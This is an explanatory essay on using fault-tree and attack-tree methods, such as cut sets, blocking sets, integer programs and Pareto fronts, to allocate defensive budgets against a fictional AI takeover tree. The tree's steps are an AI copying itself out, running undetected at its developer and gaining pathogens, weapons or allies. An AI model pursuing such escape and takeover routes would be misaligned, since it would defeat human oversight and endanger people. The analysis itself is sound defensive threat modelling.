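# Minimal cut sets and the defender's budget in an AI takeover tree

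## What is a takeover tree, and what does hardening it mean?

An AI takeover is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or several acting together, gains lasting control over human society against people's will. A takeover tree is a diagram of how that could happen. The takeover is at the top, the conditions that would bring it about are below it, and the ways to meet each condition are below that, down to single actions such as copying a program to another computer. These lowest actions are the steps, which the AI system, as attacker, has to carry out. The human defenders harden a step by making it more difficult or impossible.

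Defenders never have money for everything, so they need to know which steps matter most. That depends on how the steps join.

### Gates

Branches of the tree meet at junctions called gates. The attacker needs every branch below an AND gate, but only one below an OR gate. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ericson, 2000) gives an example of each. An AND gate describes a site that loses all its electricity only if the mains supply, the diesel generator and the backup battery all fail. An OR gate describes a valve that ends up closed if either its hardware or its software fails.

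Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, used the same gates to show how a thief could open a safe. The thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for the safe to be installed badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so they meet at an OR gate at the top of the tree. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it, which requires both getting the owner to say it and listening at the time, so those two steps meet at an AND gate lower down.

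Fault trees, which trace how a machine could fail, came out of the American missile programme. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, an early-1960s document on the Minuteman nuclear missile, credits the idea to a Bell Telephone Laboratories study of September 1962. Boeing's engineers wanted to know the probability of an accidental launch. Schneier's article replaced the faulty part with an adversary. *Attack–defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2014) credits him with making attack trees popular, though *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) traces the inspiration to older "threat logic trees". Schneier had already listed allocating a security budget among the uses of attack trees in a patent application of December 1996.

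Boeing told its contractors to assume that failures occur at random, but a thief looks for the weakest part of a system. Schneier therefore wrote down what each of the lowest actions in the tree would cost the thief and worked upward from there. An AND gate costs the sum of its branches, and an OR gate costs as much as its cheapest branch. In his example, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay so that a bribe would have to be $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief (Schneier presumes) hires thugs to make threats instead.

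### An example tree

The small takeover tree in the table and its prices are fictional. The prices are in arbitrary units of money, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and are not estimates of what a real defence would cost. An AND gate joins the three stages. Within each stage, an OR gate joins the steps, which are alternative ways through the stage.

| Stage | Ways through it | Price |
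|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep running outside human control | a1: copy itself to outside computers | 30 |
| | a2: run undetected on its developer's computers | 25 |
| 2. Gain the means to overpower people | b1: engineered pathogen | 20 |
| | b2: cyberattack on infrastructure | 60 |
| | b3: control of weapons | 30 |
| | b4: human allies in government | 50 |
| 3. Survive without human upkeep | c1: machines that maintain power and hardware | 200 |

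The three stages are joined by an AND gate because failure at any one of them would prevent a takeover. If people can find the system and switch it off, they can stop it before it uses a pathogen or a weapon. If it runs freely but cannot overpower anyone, people keep control of everything else and can go on hunting for it. If it has overpowered people but still depends on them to repair power stations and replace worn-out chips, it stops running when they stop working. Published models of AI takeover divide the subject differently and in more detail, and a reader could dispute any of the three stages, but all three are necessary in this example.

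The prices in the table are what the defender pays, whereas Schneier's dollar figures for the safe were costs to the thief. The two are easy to confuse because both are written beside a tree's lowest actions.

A route is a smallest set of steps that together achieve the takeover. The routes come out of the tree by ordinary multiplication if one follows the Boeing engineers and writes a plus sign for OR and a product for AND:

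takeover = (a1 + a2) × (b1 + b2 + b3 + b4) × c1

Multiplying out the brackets gives 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 products, and each product is a route:

- a1, b1, c1
- a1, b2, c1
- a1, b3, c1
- a1, b4, c1
- a2, b1, c1
- a2, b2, c1
- a2, b3, c1
- a2, b4, c1

Because a route is a smallest set of steps that completes the takeover, none of its steps can be dropped. An AI system that had copied itself to outside computers and was also running undetected at its developer could complete the takeover with a1, a2, b1 and c1, but those four steps are not a route because it could drop either a1 or a2 and still succeed. Fault-tree analysts call a route a minimal cut set, and Ericson calls a set with steps to spare a super set. Wideł and colleagues work through a similar tree, in which the attacker needs actions a and b and any one of c, d and e. That tree has three routes, one each for c, d and e.

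A required stage is a part of the tree that every route must pass through, in one way or another. All three stages of the example are required, but only stage 3 consists of a single step, so c1 is the only step in all eight routes. Steps a1 and a2 each appear in four routes, and each step in stage 2 appears in two. A defender who looked only for steps common to every route would find c1, the most expensive item in the table, and might overlook that stages 1 and 2 are just as unavoidable.

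The AND gate doesn't specify the order in which its conditions are met. The example therefore allows an AI system to work on a pathogen while it is still on its developer's computers. Wideł and colleagues point out that Schneier's own trees sometimes assumed an order without stating it (a thief of computer files must get at the disk before reading it), and that later authors added a third gate for conditions the attacker has to meet in sequence. Order matters to a defender who hopes to notice the early steps and react, but it doesn't change the list of routes.

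An AI system could clearly try more than these seven steps. In the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst judged realistic. Schneier advised giving the tree to someone else to add to, and repeating this over several months if necessary, but he conceded that even then an attack may have been forgotten.

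### Measures and prices

A measure is a defence that money can buy and that hardens one or more steps. Tighter security around the files that hold a trained AI model would harden a1. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would harden b1. Some measures harden more than one step. For example, close monitoring of the developer's own computers would make it more difficult for a system to run there unnoticed or to copy itself out, since the copying would start there. The table leaves out this overlap and lists a separate price for each step.

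A defensive measure can also create new work for the attacker, or new openings. Kordy and colleagues designed attack–defence trees to represent these effects by including the defender's measures as well as the attacker's actions. In their example, a company that stores customers' data hires a security guard to watch the building. The guard carries keys to every room, so an intruder can now bribe him, overpower him or steal the keys, and the company buys cameras in response. The company also demands stronger passwords, which its staff write on sticky notes. A tree that lists only attacks, as this report's example tree does, leaves out such responses.

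The prices in the table have two meanings. In the simpler one, a price is the cost of closing a step outright. Spending 20 on b1 makes the engineered pathogen impossible, while spending 19 has no effect. This matches Schneier's simplest labelling, in which each lowest action is either possible or impossible and the gates determine the labels above them. This meaning keeps the tree's logic simple, so it is the one to start with.

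Few real defences are that complete. Once closing a step is out of reach, the same figure means the cost of one unit of partial hardening: the money that cuts the attacker's chance of succeeding at the step to 1/e of what it was, or about 37% (e is the constant 2.718..., the base of natural logarithms). This is the step's hardening price. If the attacker's chance at a step is q before any spending, and the defender spends x on a step with hardening price h, the chance that remains is

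q × e^(−x/h)

Step b1 has a hardening price of 20. Suppose the AI system would succeed at it 50% of the time if nobody did anything. Spending 20 brings the chance down to about 18%, another 20 to about 7%, and a third 20 to about 2.5%. Each payment removes the same proportion of the remaining chance, so the first payments reduce it the most and no sum brings it to zero. At c1, which has a price of 200, each of these reductions would cost ten times as much. The formula is a convenient assumption about how defences behave, since a single number then describes each step.

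### One open route, or one closed stage

People in computer security often complain that the attacker has the advantage, because the defender has to guard every way in and the attacker needs only one that is unguarded. The example tree seems to bear this out. Suppose that each price buys outright closure and that the defender, worried about pathogens, cyberattacks and weapons, closes b1, b2 and b3 for 110. This blocks six of the eight routes, but the attacker needs only one of the remaining two, which run through human allies in government.

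The same tree also supports the opposite view, because every route needs three stages and blocking any one of them stops the takeover. Closing a1 and a2 instead, at a cost of 55, removes all eight routes, even if b1, b2, b3 and b4 stay open.

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, makes this second argument for computer networks. It divides an intrusion into a "kill chain" of seven phases. The first is reconnaissance, in which the intruder picks and studies a target, and the last is the theft or damage the intruder intended. The paper argues that because the intruder has to complete all seven phases, "just one mitigation disrupts the chain", and that aggressors have no inherent advantage, contrary to conventional wisdom.

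One mitigation is enough to defeat one attempt by one route, but to defeat every attempt, the defender has to close every way through some stage. The slogan leaves this out, as their own illustration shows. In December, the defenders block the delivery of a malicious file and discover that it contained an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) nobody had seen before. In March, the same intruder returns with the same exploit but new packaging and a new means of delivery, and the defences that worked at those two phases fail. The defenders stop this attempt only because they have a measure elsewhere in the chain. Delivery is a required stage, but there are several ways through it. Lockheed Martin's response team found that email attachments, websites and USB drives were the most common in its records for 2004 to 2010.

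The defender's costs combine in the opposite way to the attacker's costs that Schneier described. To block an OR gate, the defender must close every branch and pay the sum of their costs, but to block an AND gate, the defender need only close the cheapest branch. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a related reversal for machines. Any fault tree has a logical complement, which they call a success tree, that shows the ways to prevent the top event.

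The defender can have a very large advantage, because each added stage multiplies the number of routes without adding ways through the other stages. A tree with ten required stages and four ways through each has 40 steps and 1,048,576 routes, but the defender can block every route by closing the four ways through any one stage.

A defender can't choose which stage to hold just by looking for the fewest steps or the cheapest one. In the example, stage 3 has only one step, but closing it costs several times the average of the other steps. Stage 2 contains the cheapest step in the tree, b1 at 20, but a defender who starts there because of the price must close three more steps before the spending stops anything.

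## Which sets of steps must be blocked to close every route?

In the example tree, closing all the ways through one stage clearly stops the takeover. Larger trees have gates nested many levels deep, so the defender needs a procedure that lists every set of steps that would stop the takeover if blocked, then finds the cheapest. Reliability engineers developed such procedures for fault trees in the 1970s, and computer-security researchers developed others for networks about thirty years later. The two groups use the term "cut set" with opposite meanings.

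### Cut sets and path sets

In a fault tree, a cut set is a group of lowest-level events that together cause the top event. A path set is a group of lowest-level events that would rule out the top event if none of them happened. *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems* (Vatn, 2011) gives both definitions, and calls a set of either kind minimal if removing any event would stop it from being one. So a minimal cut set is one of the attacker's routes, and a minimal path set is one of the defender's blocking sets.

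The terms "path" and "cut" make sense if one pictures a machine as a connection, such as an electricity supply, that runs through working parts from one end to the other. A set of working parts that keeps the connection going is a path, and a set of failures that severs it is a cut. An attack graph is a diagram of the states a computer network can be in, with lines for the actions that take an intruder from one state to the next. Here the intruder travels from one end to the other, so the defender does the cutting. Tang (2008), in *Complex Attack Analysis and Safeguard Selection*, looks for a cut set that includes at least one line from every possible attack. Alhomidi and Reed (2013), in *Security Countermeasures Selection Using Attack Graphs*, use "minimum cut set" for the places where countermeasures should go.

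| | Fault-tree analysis | Attack graphs |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs (route) | minimal cut set | attack path |
| What the defender needs (blocking set) | minimal path set | cut set or critical set |

A defender who ran standard fault-tree software on the example tree and mistook its minimal cut sets for lists of steps to close might start by closing a1, b1 and c1, at a cost of 250. Closing c1 alone has the same effect for 200, and closing a1 and a2 does so for 55.

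A blocking set can be minimal without being the minimum. The four steps of stage 2 form a minimal blocking set, because leaving out any one of them would reopen the tree, but a1 and a2 form a smaller and cheaper one.

### From the tree to its routes

The best-known way of listing a tree's routes is MOCUS, which Fussell and Vesely proposed in 1972. Rauzy (2003), in *Toward an efficient implementation of the MOCUS algorithm*, describes it as the core of many fault-tree programs. The method starts with a list that contains only the top event and works downwards, replacing each gate with its inputs. Olmes and Wolf (1979), in *A Modular Approach to Fault Tree Analysis*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explain the two effects this has. An AND gate makes a row longer, because the attacker needs all its inputs. An OR gate makes more rows, because each input is a separate possibility.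 For the example tree the list develops as follows:

1. takeover
2. stage 1, stage 2, stage 3 (one row, because the top gate is an AND)
3. a1, stage 2, stage 3; and a2, stage 2, stage 3 (two rows)
4. a1 or a2, with one of b1 to b4, and stage 3 (eight rows)
5. the same eight rows, with c1 in place of stage 3

These are the eight routes found by multiplying out the brackets. The older program PREP had an option that instead tested combinations of events one at a time to see whether each would cause the top event. With seven steps that takes at most 127 tests, but with forty steps it could take more than a trillion.

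Each step in the example occurs only once, so no routes need to be deleted from the list. Olmes and Wolf work through a tree with nine events, where events 3 and 7 each occur twice. Expanding the tree gives eight rows, one of which is {3, 6, 7}. Four of the others contain those three events plus extra ones, so they aren't minimal and the analyst deletes them. The remaining four routes are {3, 6, 7}, {4, 5, 6, 7}, {1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8} and {1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 9}.

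Lists of minimal cut sets get long quickly. Olmes and Wolf count 100 for a reactor's protective circuit with 29 events and 19 gates. But 84 of these follow only 14 patterns, because any of six components can replace another in a cut set. Olmes and Wolf call a block like this a module, meaning a set of events that affects the rest of the tree only through whether the set as a whole has failed. Their program kept modules whole, and on the tree for a reactor's high-pressure cooling system it ran 25 times faster than MOCUS did when listing the cut sets. The three stages of the example tree are also modules, so it is possible to reason about stages without going through the routes.

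An analyst who builds a tree only from AND and OR gates assumes that the attacker keeps whatever it has gained. Tang makes the same assumption for computer networks and argues that it errs on the safe side, since the analysis may include attacks that wouldn't work but won't omit any that would. If it does include some that wouldn't work, the defender spends money closing routes that were never open.

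### From the routes to the blocking sets

To find the blocking sets, the analyst changes every AND gate to an OR gate and every OR gate to an AND gate, replaces each step with its prevention, and runs the same expansion again. This works because closing any one branch blocks an AND gate, while blocking an OR gate requires closing every branch. Vatn states as a theorem that a tree's minimal path sets (its minimal blocking sets) are the minimal cut sets of the swapped tree, which analysts call its dual. Ruijters and Stoelinga (2015) note in *Fault Tree Analysis: A survey* that any program that finds minimal cut sets can therefore also find minimal path sets.

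If each symbol now means that the defender has closed the step, the dual of the example is

takeover prevented = (a1 × a2) + (b1 × b2 × b3 × b4) + c1

The top gate has become an OR, so the first substitution gives three rows, one for each stage. The gates inside the stages have become ANDs, so they lengthen their rows without adding any. The blocking sets are

- {a1, a2}
- {b1, b2, b3, b4}
- {c1}

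A blocking set must contain at least one step from every route. If it missed a route, the attacker could still complete that one. Blocking a step in every route is also enough, because an attacker has to complete some route to succeed. Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) state the same condition for networks in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*. Mathematicians call a set that shares at least one element with every set in a collection a hitting set, so the defender's problem is to find a hitting set for the routes.

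The same reasoning shows why the example has only three blocking sets. If the defender leaves one step open in each of the three stages, those steps form a route and the takeover is still possible. To prevent it, the defender has to block every step in at least one stage.

The blocking sets don't always correspond so neatly to visible parts of the diagram. Olmes and Wolf's nine-event tree has four routes but six blocking sets: {6}, {7}, {3, 5}, {1, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 8, 9}. Blocking either event 6 or event 7 is enough because both occur in all four routes. An analyst looking at the diagram could easily miss {3, 5}.

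Some trees also contain voting gates, where the attacker needs any k of n branches. The defender then has to block n − k + 1 of them. For example, if an AI system needs to disable any two of three communications networks, the defender has to protect two. Ruijters and Stoelinga's general rule gives n − k, which is one too few, but their example is correct. In it, a computer fails if two of its three memory units fail, and the path set they list includes two working units.

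### The cheapest blocking set

The defender can find the cheapest blocking set by listing all the sets and adding up the prices in each. The defender can also skip the list and work up from the bottom of the original tree, adding the prices at each OR gate and taking the cheapest branch at each AND gate. This is the same as applying Schneier's rule for the thief to the dual tree.

| Blocking set | Number of steps | Price |
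|---|---|---|
| a1, a2 | 2 | 30 + 25 = 55 |
| b1, b2, b3, b4 | 4 | 20 + 60 + 30 + 50 = 160 |
| c1 | 1 | 200 |

The top gate is an AND, so the whole tree costs 55 to close. The set with the fewest steps is the most expensive, costing more than three and a half times as much as the cheapest. The answer is fairly robust in this case, since the cost of stage 1 could nearly triple before stage 2 became the better choice.

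The rule is fast because it processes each gate only once. For the tree with ten stages and four ways through each, it takes thirty additions and nine comparisons, even though the tree has more than a million routes.

### Steps that occur in several places

The bottom-up rule assumes that each step occurs only once. Suppose both ways through stage 1 need a stolen administrator password. The AI system also needs an unguarded outgoing connection to copy itself out, or a way to falsify the usage logs to run undetected. Guarding the connection still costs 30 and protecting the logs still costs 25. Protecting the password costs 40.

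Stage 1 now has two AND gates under it, and the rule takes the cheapest branch at each. It selects the connection at 30 and the logs at 25, for a total of 55. But protecting the password would block both ways at once for 40. The rule misses this because it treats each gate separately, and 40 is more than either 30 or 25. If protecting the password cost only 20, the rule would select it at both gates and count it twice, giving a total of 40 instead of 20.

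*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) explains that both errors occur because a calculation that works up through the tree can use only what lies below each gate, so it cannot detect that a neighbouring branch contains the same step. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) describes the result as counting a cost twice. Repeated steps also distort probabilities. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with a probability of 0.1. Treating the inputs as independent gives 0.01, which understates the probability by a factor of ten.

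*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* proves that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when branches can share steps, even if the tree has only AND and OR gates. Finding the smallest blocking set is just as hard, because swapping the AND and OR gates turns the defender's problem into the attacker's. No known method for either problem is guaranteed to stay fast as the tree grows, and finding one would also give fast methods for many other problems where none has been found.

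Jha and colleagues reached the same conclusion from attack graphs. Fast exact methods for finding the smallest set of lines that separates two points in an ordinary graph have existed for decades. An attack graph is harder because one action, such as exploiting a particular software flaw, can appear on many lines, and removing the action removes all of them. The smallest set of actions to remove is a minimum hitting set, and they show that finding it is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with answers that are easy to check). An attack graph whose size grows in proportion to n can also contain routes that use 2ⁿ different sets of actions. The graphs are large even for small networks. When Jha and colleagues extended their illustration from two target computers to four and from four kinds of action to eight, the graph had 5,948 states and 68,364 lines.

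#### Approximate and exact answers

Their remedy is a greedy algorithm that picks the action appearing in the most remaining routes, removes those routes, and repeats until none is left. In the example tree it would pick c1, which is in all eight routes, and stop. That is the smallest blocking set, but it costs 200. If the defender instead ranks actions by the number of remaining routes they appear in divided by their price, a2 comes first, with four routes for 25. The other four routes all use a1, which ranks highest next, and blocking both actions costs 55.

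Jha and colleagues also guarantee that the greedy set is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/d times as large as the smallest one, where d is the largest number of routes that any one step appears in. In the example, d is 8 and the factor is about 2.7. In the tree with ten stages, each step is in 262,144 routes and the factor is about 13. The smallest blocking set there has four steps, so the guarantee allows up to 52, which is more than the 40 steps in the tree. A defender with a large tree therefore can't rely on the guarantee alone. The algorithm would still find a set of four in this tree, because once it blocks one step in a stage, each of the other steps in that stage is in more of the remaining routes than any step elsewhere.

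Exact answers are often within reach too, since NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Tang writes the choice as an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem for which good software exists. Each step gets a variable that is 1 if the defender closes it and 0 if not. For the example tree the program would be

minimise 30a1 + 25a2 + 20b1 + 60b2 + 30b3 + 50b4 + 200c1

subject to a1 + b1 + c1 ≥ 1, and a similar condition for each of the other seven routes

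Each condition requires the defender to close at least one step of that route, and the solution is a1 = a2 = 1 with every other variable 0. Tang's prototype handled simulated networks with thousands of computers, although its efficiency depended heavily on how detailed the network model was. Alhomidi and Reed use a genetic algorithm, which starts from random selections of lines to cut, combines and alters them, and keeps the cheapest selections that separate the intruder from the target. This can find good answers but doesn't prove that they are the best.

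Another exact approach converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, in which each point branches on whether one step has happened. Ruijters and Stoelinga report that this is usually faster than expanding formulas. However, the size of the diagram depends on the order in which the steps are checked, and they show one small tree whose diagram needs 13 points in one order and 9 in another.

Analysts sometimes shorten very long lists by ignoring routes above a certain length. This is often reasonable for machines, because many components rarely fail together by chance, but an attacker can carry out a long route on purpose. Each omitted route also removes a condition the defender must meet, so the calculated budget can only shrink or stay the same, and the resulting defense may leave a real route open. Stack and Francis (1980) warn in *Vital Area Analysis Using SETS* that, in studies of sabotage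 at nuclear plants, such truncation could leave areas that need protection off the list.

### Ranking steps one at a time

A defender could score each step and start with the highest, instead of looking for sets. Reliability engineers have several such scores, called importance measures. Lambert (1975) applied them to system design and fault diagnosis in *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*.

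Birnbaum's measure is the chance of the top event if the step is certain to succeed, minus the chance if the step is impossible. It doesn't depend on how likely the step is. The Fussell-Vesely measure is the chance that the attacker completes at least one route containing the step, divided by the chance of the top event. This is the share of takeovers in which the step belongs to a completed route.

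Suppose the seven steps of the example are independent and each succeeds half the time. The chance of getting through stage 1 is then 75%, through stage 2 about 94% and through stage 3 50%, so the chance of a takeover is about 35%. For any one step, the other six can succeed or fail in 64 equally likely combinations, and Birnbaum's measure is the share of those combinations in which that step decides the outcome.

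| Step | Combinations in which it decides | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Takeover chance removed by closing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 or a2 (each) | 15 of 64 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 33% |
| b1, b2, b3 or b4 (each) | 3 of 64 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 7% |
| c1 | 45 of 64 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 100% |

Both measures rank c1 first, and neither accounts for the cost of closing it. The Fussell-Vesely score is also easy to misread as the share of takeovers that closing a step would prevent. The engineered pathogen plays a part in 53% of takeovers, but closing it would prevent only 7%, because the attacker usually has another way through stage 2. Olmes and Wolf show that the two quantities are the same when failures are rare, and they regard the approximation behind this as safe for probabilities below about 1 in 100. Reactor components can meet that condition, but nobody can assume that a capable attacker's steps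 do.

The scores also change as the defender closes steps. Closing a2 doubles a1's Birnbaum score, from 0.23 to 0.47. Closing b1, b2 and b3 multiplies b4's score by eight, from 0.05 to 0.38, because b4 is then the only way through its stage. A ranking made before the defender closes any steps therefore undervalues the step that would complete a blocking set.

The largest error comes from treating the attacker's choices as chance events. The calculation above assumes that the AI system attempts all seven steps and that each one works or fails by luck. If it instead attempts only one route, still with an even chance at each step, its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If the defender closes b1, the attacker switches to b2 and the chance is still 12.5%. Closing a1, a2 or any other single step except c1 also leaves it unchanged. Measured one at a time, six of the seven steps therefore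 have no importance against this attacker, even though closing a1 and a2 together reduces its chance to zero.

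## Which measures should a fixed budget buy?

Closing every route in the example tree costs at least 55. A defender with only 50 can't rule out a takeover, so they need a way to compare the sets of measures they can afford. The comparison is simplest if paying for a measure closes a step completely. Dividing money among steps that can only be partly closed is a different problem with different answers.

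### Measures and the attacker's replies

In an attack–defence tree, such as the one with the bribable security guard, each node belongs to either the attacker or the defender and can have one countermeasure, which belongs to the other side. A side achieves its node if enough of the branches below it succeed and any countermeasure fails. The countermeasure can have branches and a countermeasure of its own, and so on.

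In *How well can I secure my system?*, Kordy and Wideł (2017) give the example of Eve, who wants the password to Bob's Windows account. She can guess it, or she can steal the computer's file of scrambled passwords and run a cracking program on it. Bob can defeat the cracking program by choosing a very strong password. He can also protect the file by encrypting his disk, which he unlocks with either a second password or a key file on a separate disk. Eve can respond by watching him type the second password or by stealing the disk that holds the key file. Bob can keep her from seeing the password by taking a security course that teaches him never to type one while someone is looking.

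To work out what the tree means, Kordy and Wideł first list Eve's attack strategies, which are the smallest sets of actions that succeed against at least one possible choice of measures by Bob. Eve has five strategies. She can guess the password, steal the file and crack it, or combine the theft with eavesdropping, stealing the key disk, or both. For each strategy, they then list every smallest set of measures that would defeat it. If Eve steals the file and eavesdrops, for example, Bob can stop her with a strong password, the key file, or the second password and the security course together. The tree yields ten such pairs of an attack and a defence.

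Older ways of reading attack–defence trees covered only one side's options. Suppose the defender can stop an attack only by using two measures at once. The older reading lists the attacker's options, which are to carry out the attack and disrupt either measure, but it doesn't show that the defender must use both. In a tree without replies, such as the example tree, the new reading gives the familiar result that the attack strategies are the eight routes, and a measure against any one step of a route defeats that route.

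### Choosing with yes/no variables

The integer program for the cheapest blocking set required the defender to close at least one step of every route. No purchase for 50 meets all eight conditions, so Kordy and Wideł's program allows attacks to stay open and keeps track of them. It has three kinds of variable, each of which is 0 or 1:

- x, for each measure, is 1 if the defender buys it.
- f, for each set of measures that would defeat some attack, is 1 if the defender lacks at least one measure in the set.
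- z, for each attack strategy, is 1 if the attack still succeeds.

One constraint holds the total price of the purchases within the budget. The others tie the variables together, so that z is 1 for an attack when every set of measures that could defeat it is incomplete, and 0 as soon as one set is complete. For the example tree, the f variables drop out and the program shrinks to

minimise z1 + z2 + ... + z8

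subject to 30a1 + 25a2 + 20b1 + 60b2 + 30b3 + 50b4 + 200c1 ≤ 50

and a1 + b1 + c1 + z1 ≥ 1, with a similar condition for each of the other seven routes

If the defender buys nothing against the first route, z1 has to be 1 and the route adds to the total.

Minimising the number of open attacks is what Kordy and Wideł call the coverage problem. They give two other objectives. The defender can minimise the damage of the worst attack that remains open, or maximise the cost of the cheapest one. For the latter, the program maximises a number C, subject to one condition for each attack:

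C ≤ z × (cost of this attack) + (1 − z) × (cost of all attacks added together)

C cannot exceed the cost of any open attack, but the limit for a closed attack is so high that it has no effect.

Bob's budget is 50 minutes of study. Learning to choose a strong password would take him 60 minutes, disk encryption with a password 20, encryption with a key file 30, and the security course 25. The program selects encryption with a password and the course, which together take 45 minutes and defeat all four attack strategies. If the course took 45 minutes, the best choice would be both kinds of encryption, which defeat three of the four.

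Eve has five strategies, however. Nothing in the tree counters guessing, so guessing appears in none of the ten pairs and the program doesn't count it. Bob can spend his time optimally, cover all four counted attacks, and still lose his password to a lucky guess. The same would happen in a takeover tree if nobody had found a measure against one of the steps. A coverage score therefore needs to come with a list of the attacks that no available measure counters. The count also depends on how much detail the analyst has drawn. Three of the four counted attacks include a reply to encryption, which Bob might never install.

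The size of a tree is a poor guide to how long the calculation takes. Kordy and Wideł's prototype took about a third of a second for a random tree of 500 nodes, but it ran for more than an hour on the integer program for a tree of 100 nodes with only 25 attack strategies. Their method also assumes that no action appears twice in the tree and that every action succeeds.

### Spending 50 on the example tree

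Comparing purchases by the burden they put on the attacker requires a second set of figures. Suppose the burden is 5 for step a1, 8 for a2, 10 for b1, 12 for b2, 20 for b3, 15 for b4 and 6 for c1, measured in the attacker's own resources, such as computing power or the risk of discovery. These figures are invented, like the defender's prices, and the two scales are unrelated. The least burdensome route is then a1, b1, c1, with a total of 5 + 10 + 6 = 21.

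| Purchase | Price | Routes closed | Cheapest open route |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 of 8 | 21 |
| b1 | 20 | 2 of 8 | 23 |
| a2 | 25 | 4 of 8 | 21 |
| a1 | 30 | 4 of 8 | 24 |
| a2 and b1 | 45 | 5 of 8 | 23 |
| a1 and b1 | 50 | 5 of 8 | 26 |
| a1 and a2 | 55 | 8 of 8 | none |

A budget of 50 can close at most five routes, either by closing a1 and b1 or by closing a2 and b1. Closing a1 and b1 raises the cost of the attacker's cheapest route to 26, while closing a2 and b1 leaves a route that costs 23. A defender who looked only at the number of routes would miss this difference and choose a2 and b1 to save 5. Closing a2 alone removes half of the routes but doesn't raise the attacker's cost, because a1 was already the cheaper way through stage 1.

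After the defender buys a1 and b1, an attacker with enough resources still has three routes. All three use a2 and c1, and they cost 26 in total with b2, 29 with b4 or 34 with b3. The budget of 50 therefore stops only attackers who could pay 21 but not 26. A budget of 55 would have stopped every attacker.

Neither score predicts that jump, and in larger trees one score can show progress towards it when the other doesn't. Suppose the defender of the tree with ten stages and four ways through each has the budget to close three steps. Closing three ways through the same stage leaves a quarter of the routes open, while closing one way in each of three stages leaves about 42% open. Counting routes therefore favours concentrating on one stage. But if the four ways through a stage all cost the attacker the same, closing three of them doesn't raise the cost of the cheapest route, so that score shows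 no progress until the fourth is closed.

### One measure that covers several steps

Close monitoring of the developer's computers would harden both a1 and a2, which their separate prices don't reflect. If monitoring good enough to close both costs 45 in total, the defender can close all eight routes and have 5 left in the budget.

A defender who priced the tree step by step would miss it, as with the stolen password, because 45 is more than either 30 or 25. The password was a single step in two places, whereas here the steps are different and only the measure is shared. The remedy is to attach prices to measures and to record which steps each measure covers. In the integer program, monitoring gets a variable m of its own, which appears in the condition for every route that uses a1 or a2:

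a1 + m + b1 + c1 + z1 ≥ 1

Dewri, Poolsappasit and colleagues (2007), in *Optimal Security Hardening Using Multi-objective Optimization on Attack Tree Models of Networks*, keep this record in a "coverage matrix". Their example is a network of four computers with 19 possible measures, such as patching a program, disabling it, or disconnecting a machine from the Internet. These measures can be combined in 524,288 ways. The researchers assign a damage value to each stage of an intrusion instead of counting open routes, then look for the combinations with the best trade-off between money spent and damage still possible.

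Dewri and colleagues also ask what happens if a measure fails. One efficient purchase combined a patch for a flawed chat program on the main data server with tighter permissions on the mail server, but most of the benefit was lost if the patch failed. They then required that the failure of any single measure not increase the possible damage. Of the purchases that had looked optimal, only buying nothing met this condition. The robust purchase they favour costs 12 on their scale and reduces the possible damage from 58.8 to 13.5. It is robust partly because it includes both patching and disabling the chat program on the data server, which would waste money if either measure were certain to work.

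In the example tree, the defender would need to buy the monitoring and both of the separate measures against a1 and a2, for 100 in total, to keep stage 1 closed after any one failure. That is nearly twice the lowest cost of closing the stage with separate measures, but less than the 160 it costs to close stage 2 once.

### Every budget at once

A defender who doesn't yet know the budget, or who wants to argue for a larger one, needs to see what each amount would buy. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) computes this as a Pareto front, the list of pairs of defender spending and attacker cost that no other pair beats. One pair beats another if the defender spends no more, the attacker must spend at least as much, and the pairs differ. The calculation assumes that the defender acts first and that the attacker sees the defences,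 then chooses the cheapest attack that still works.

If no step or measure is shared, the method works up from the bottom of the tree. Each step of the example starts with two pairs. For a1 they are (0, 5) if the defender does nothing and (30, ∞) if the defender closes it. At an OR gate, the defender's spending adds up and the attacker takes the cheaper branch. Combining a1 with a2 gives four pairs for stage 1:

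- (0, 5): the defender buys nothing
- (25, 5): the defender closes a2
- (30, 8): the defender closes a1
- (55, ∞): the defender closes both

The method discards (25, 5), because the defender has spent 25 without costing the attacker anything. Stage 2 keeps five pairs and stage 3 keeps two. At the AND gate on top, both sides' costs add up. There are 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 combinations to check there, compared with 128 possible purchases, and five of them survive:

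(0, 21), (20, 23), (30, 24), (50, 26), (55, ∞)

The first 50 of spending raises the attacker's cost by only 5, and the next 5 makes the takeover impossible. If monitoring is available for 45, (45, ∞) replaces the last two pairs.

The method also works for quantities other than money. It needs a set of values, an operation for combining the actions an attacker has to take together, and an order for ranking the alternatives, which form a structure called a semiring. For cost, the operation is addition and the attacker prefers the lowest total. For skill, the operation is taking the maximum, since an attack demands as much skill as its most difficult action. For probability, the operation is multiplication and the attacker prefers the highest result. The two sides can use different scales, so a defender could compare money spent with the skill an attacker would need.

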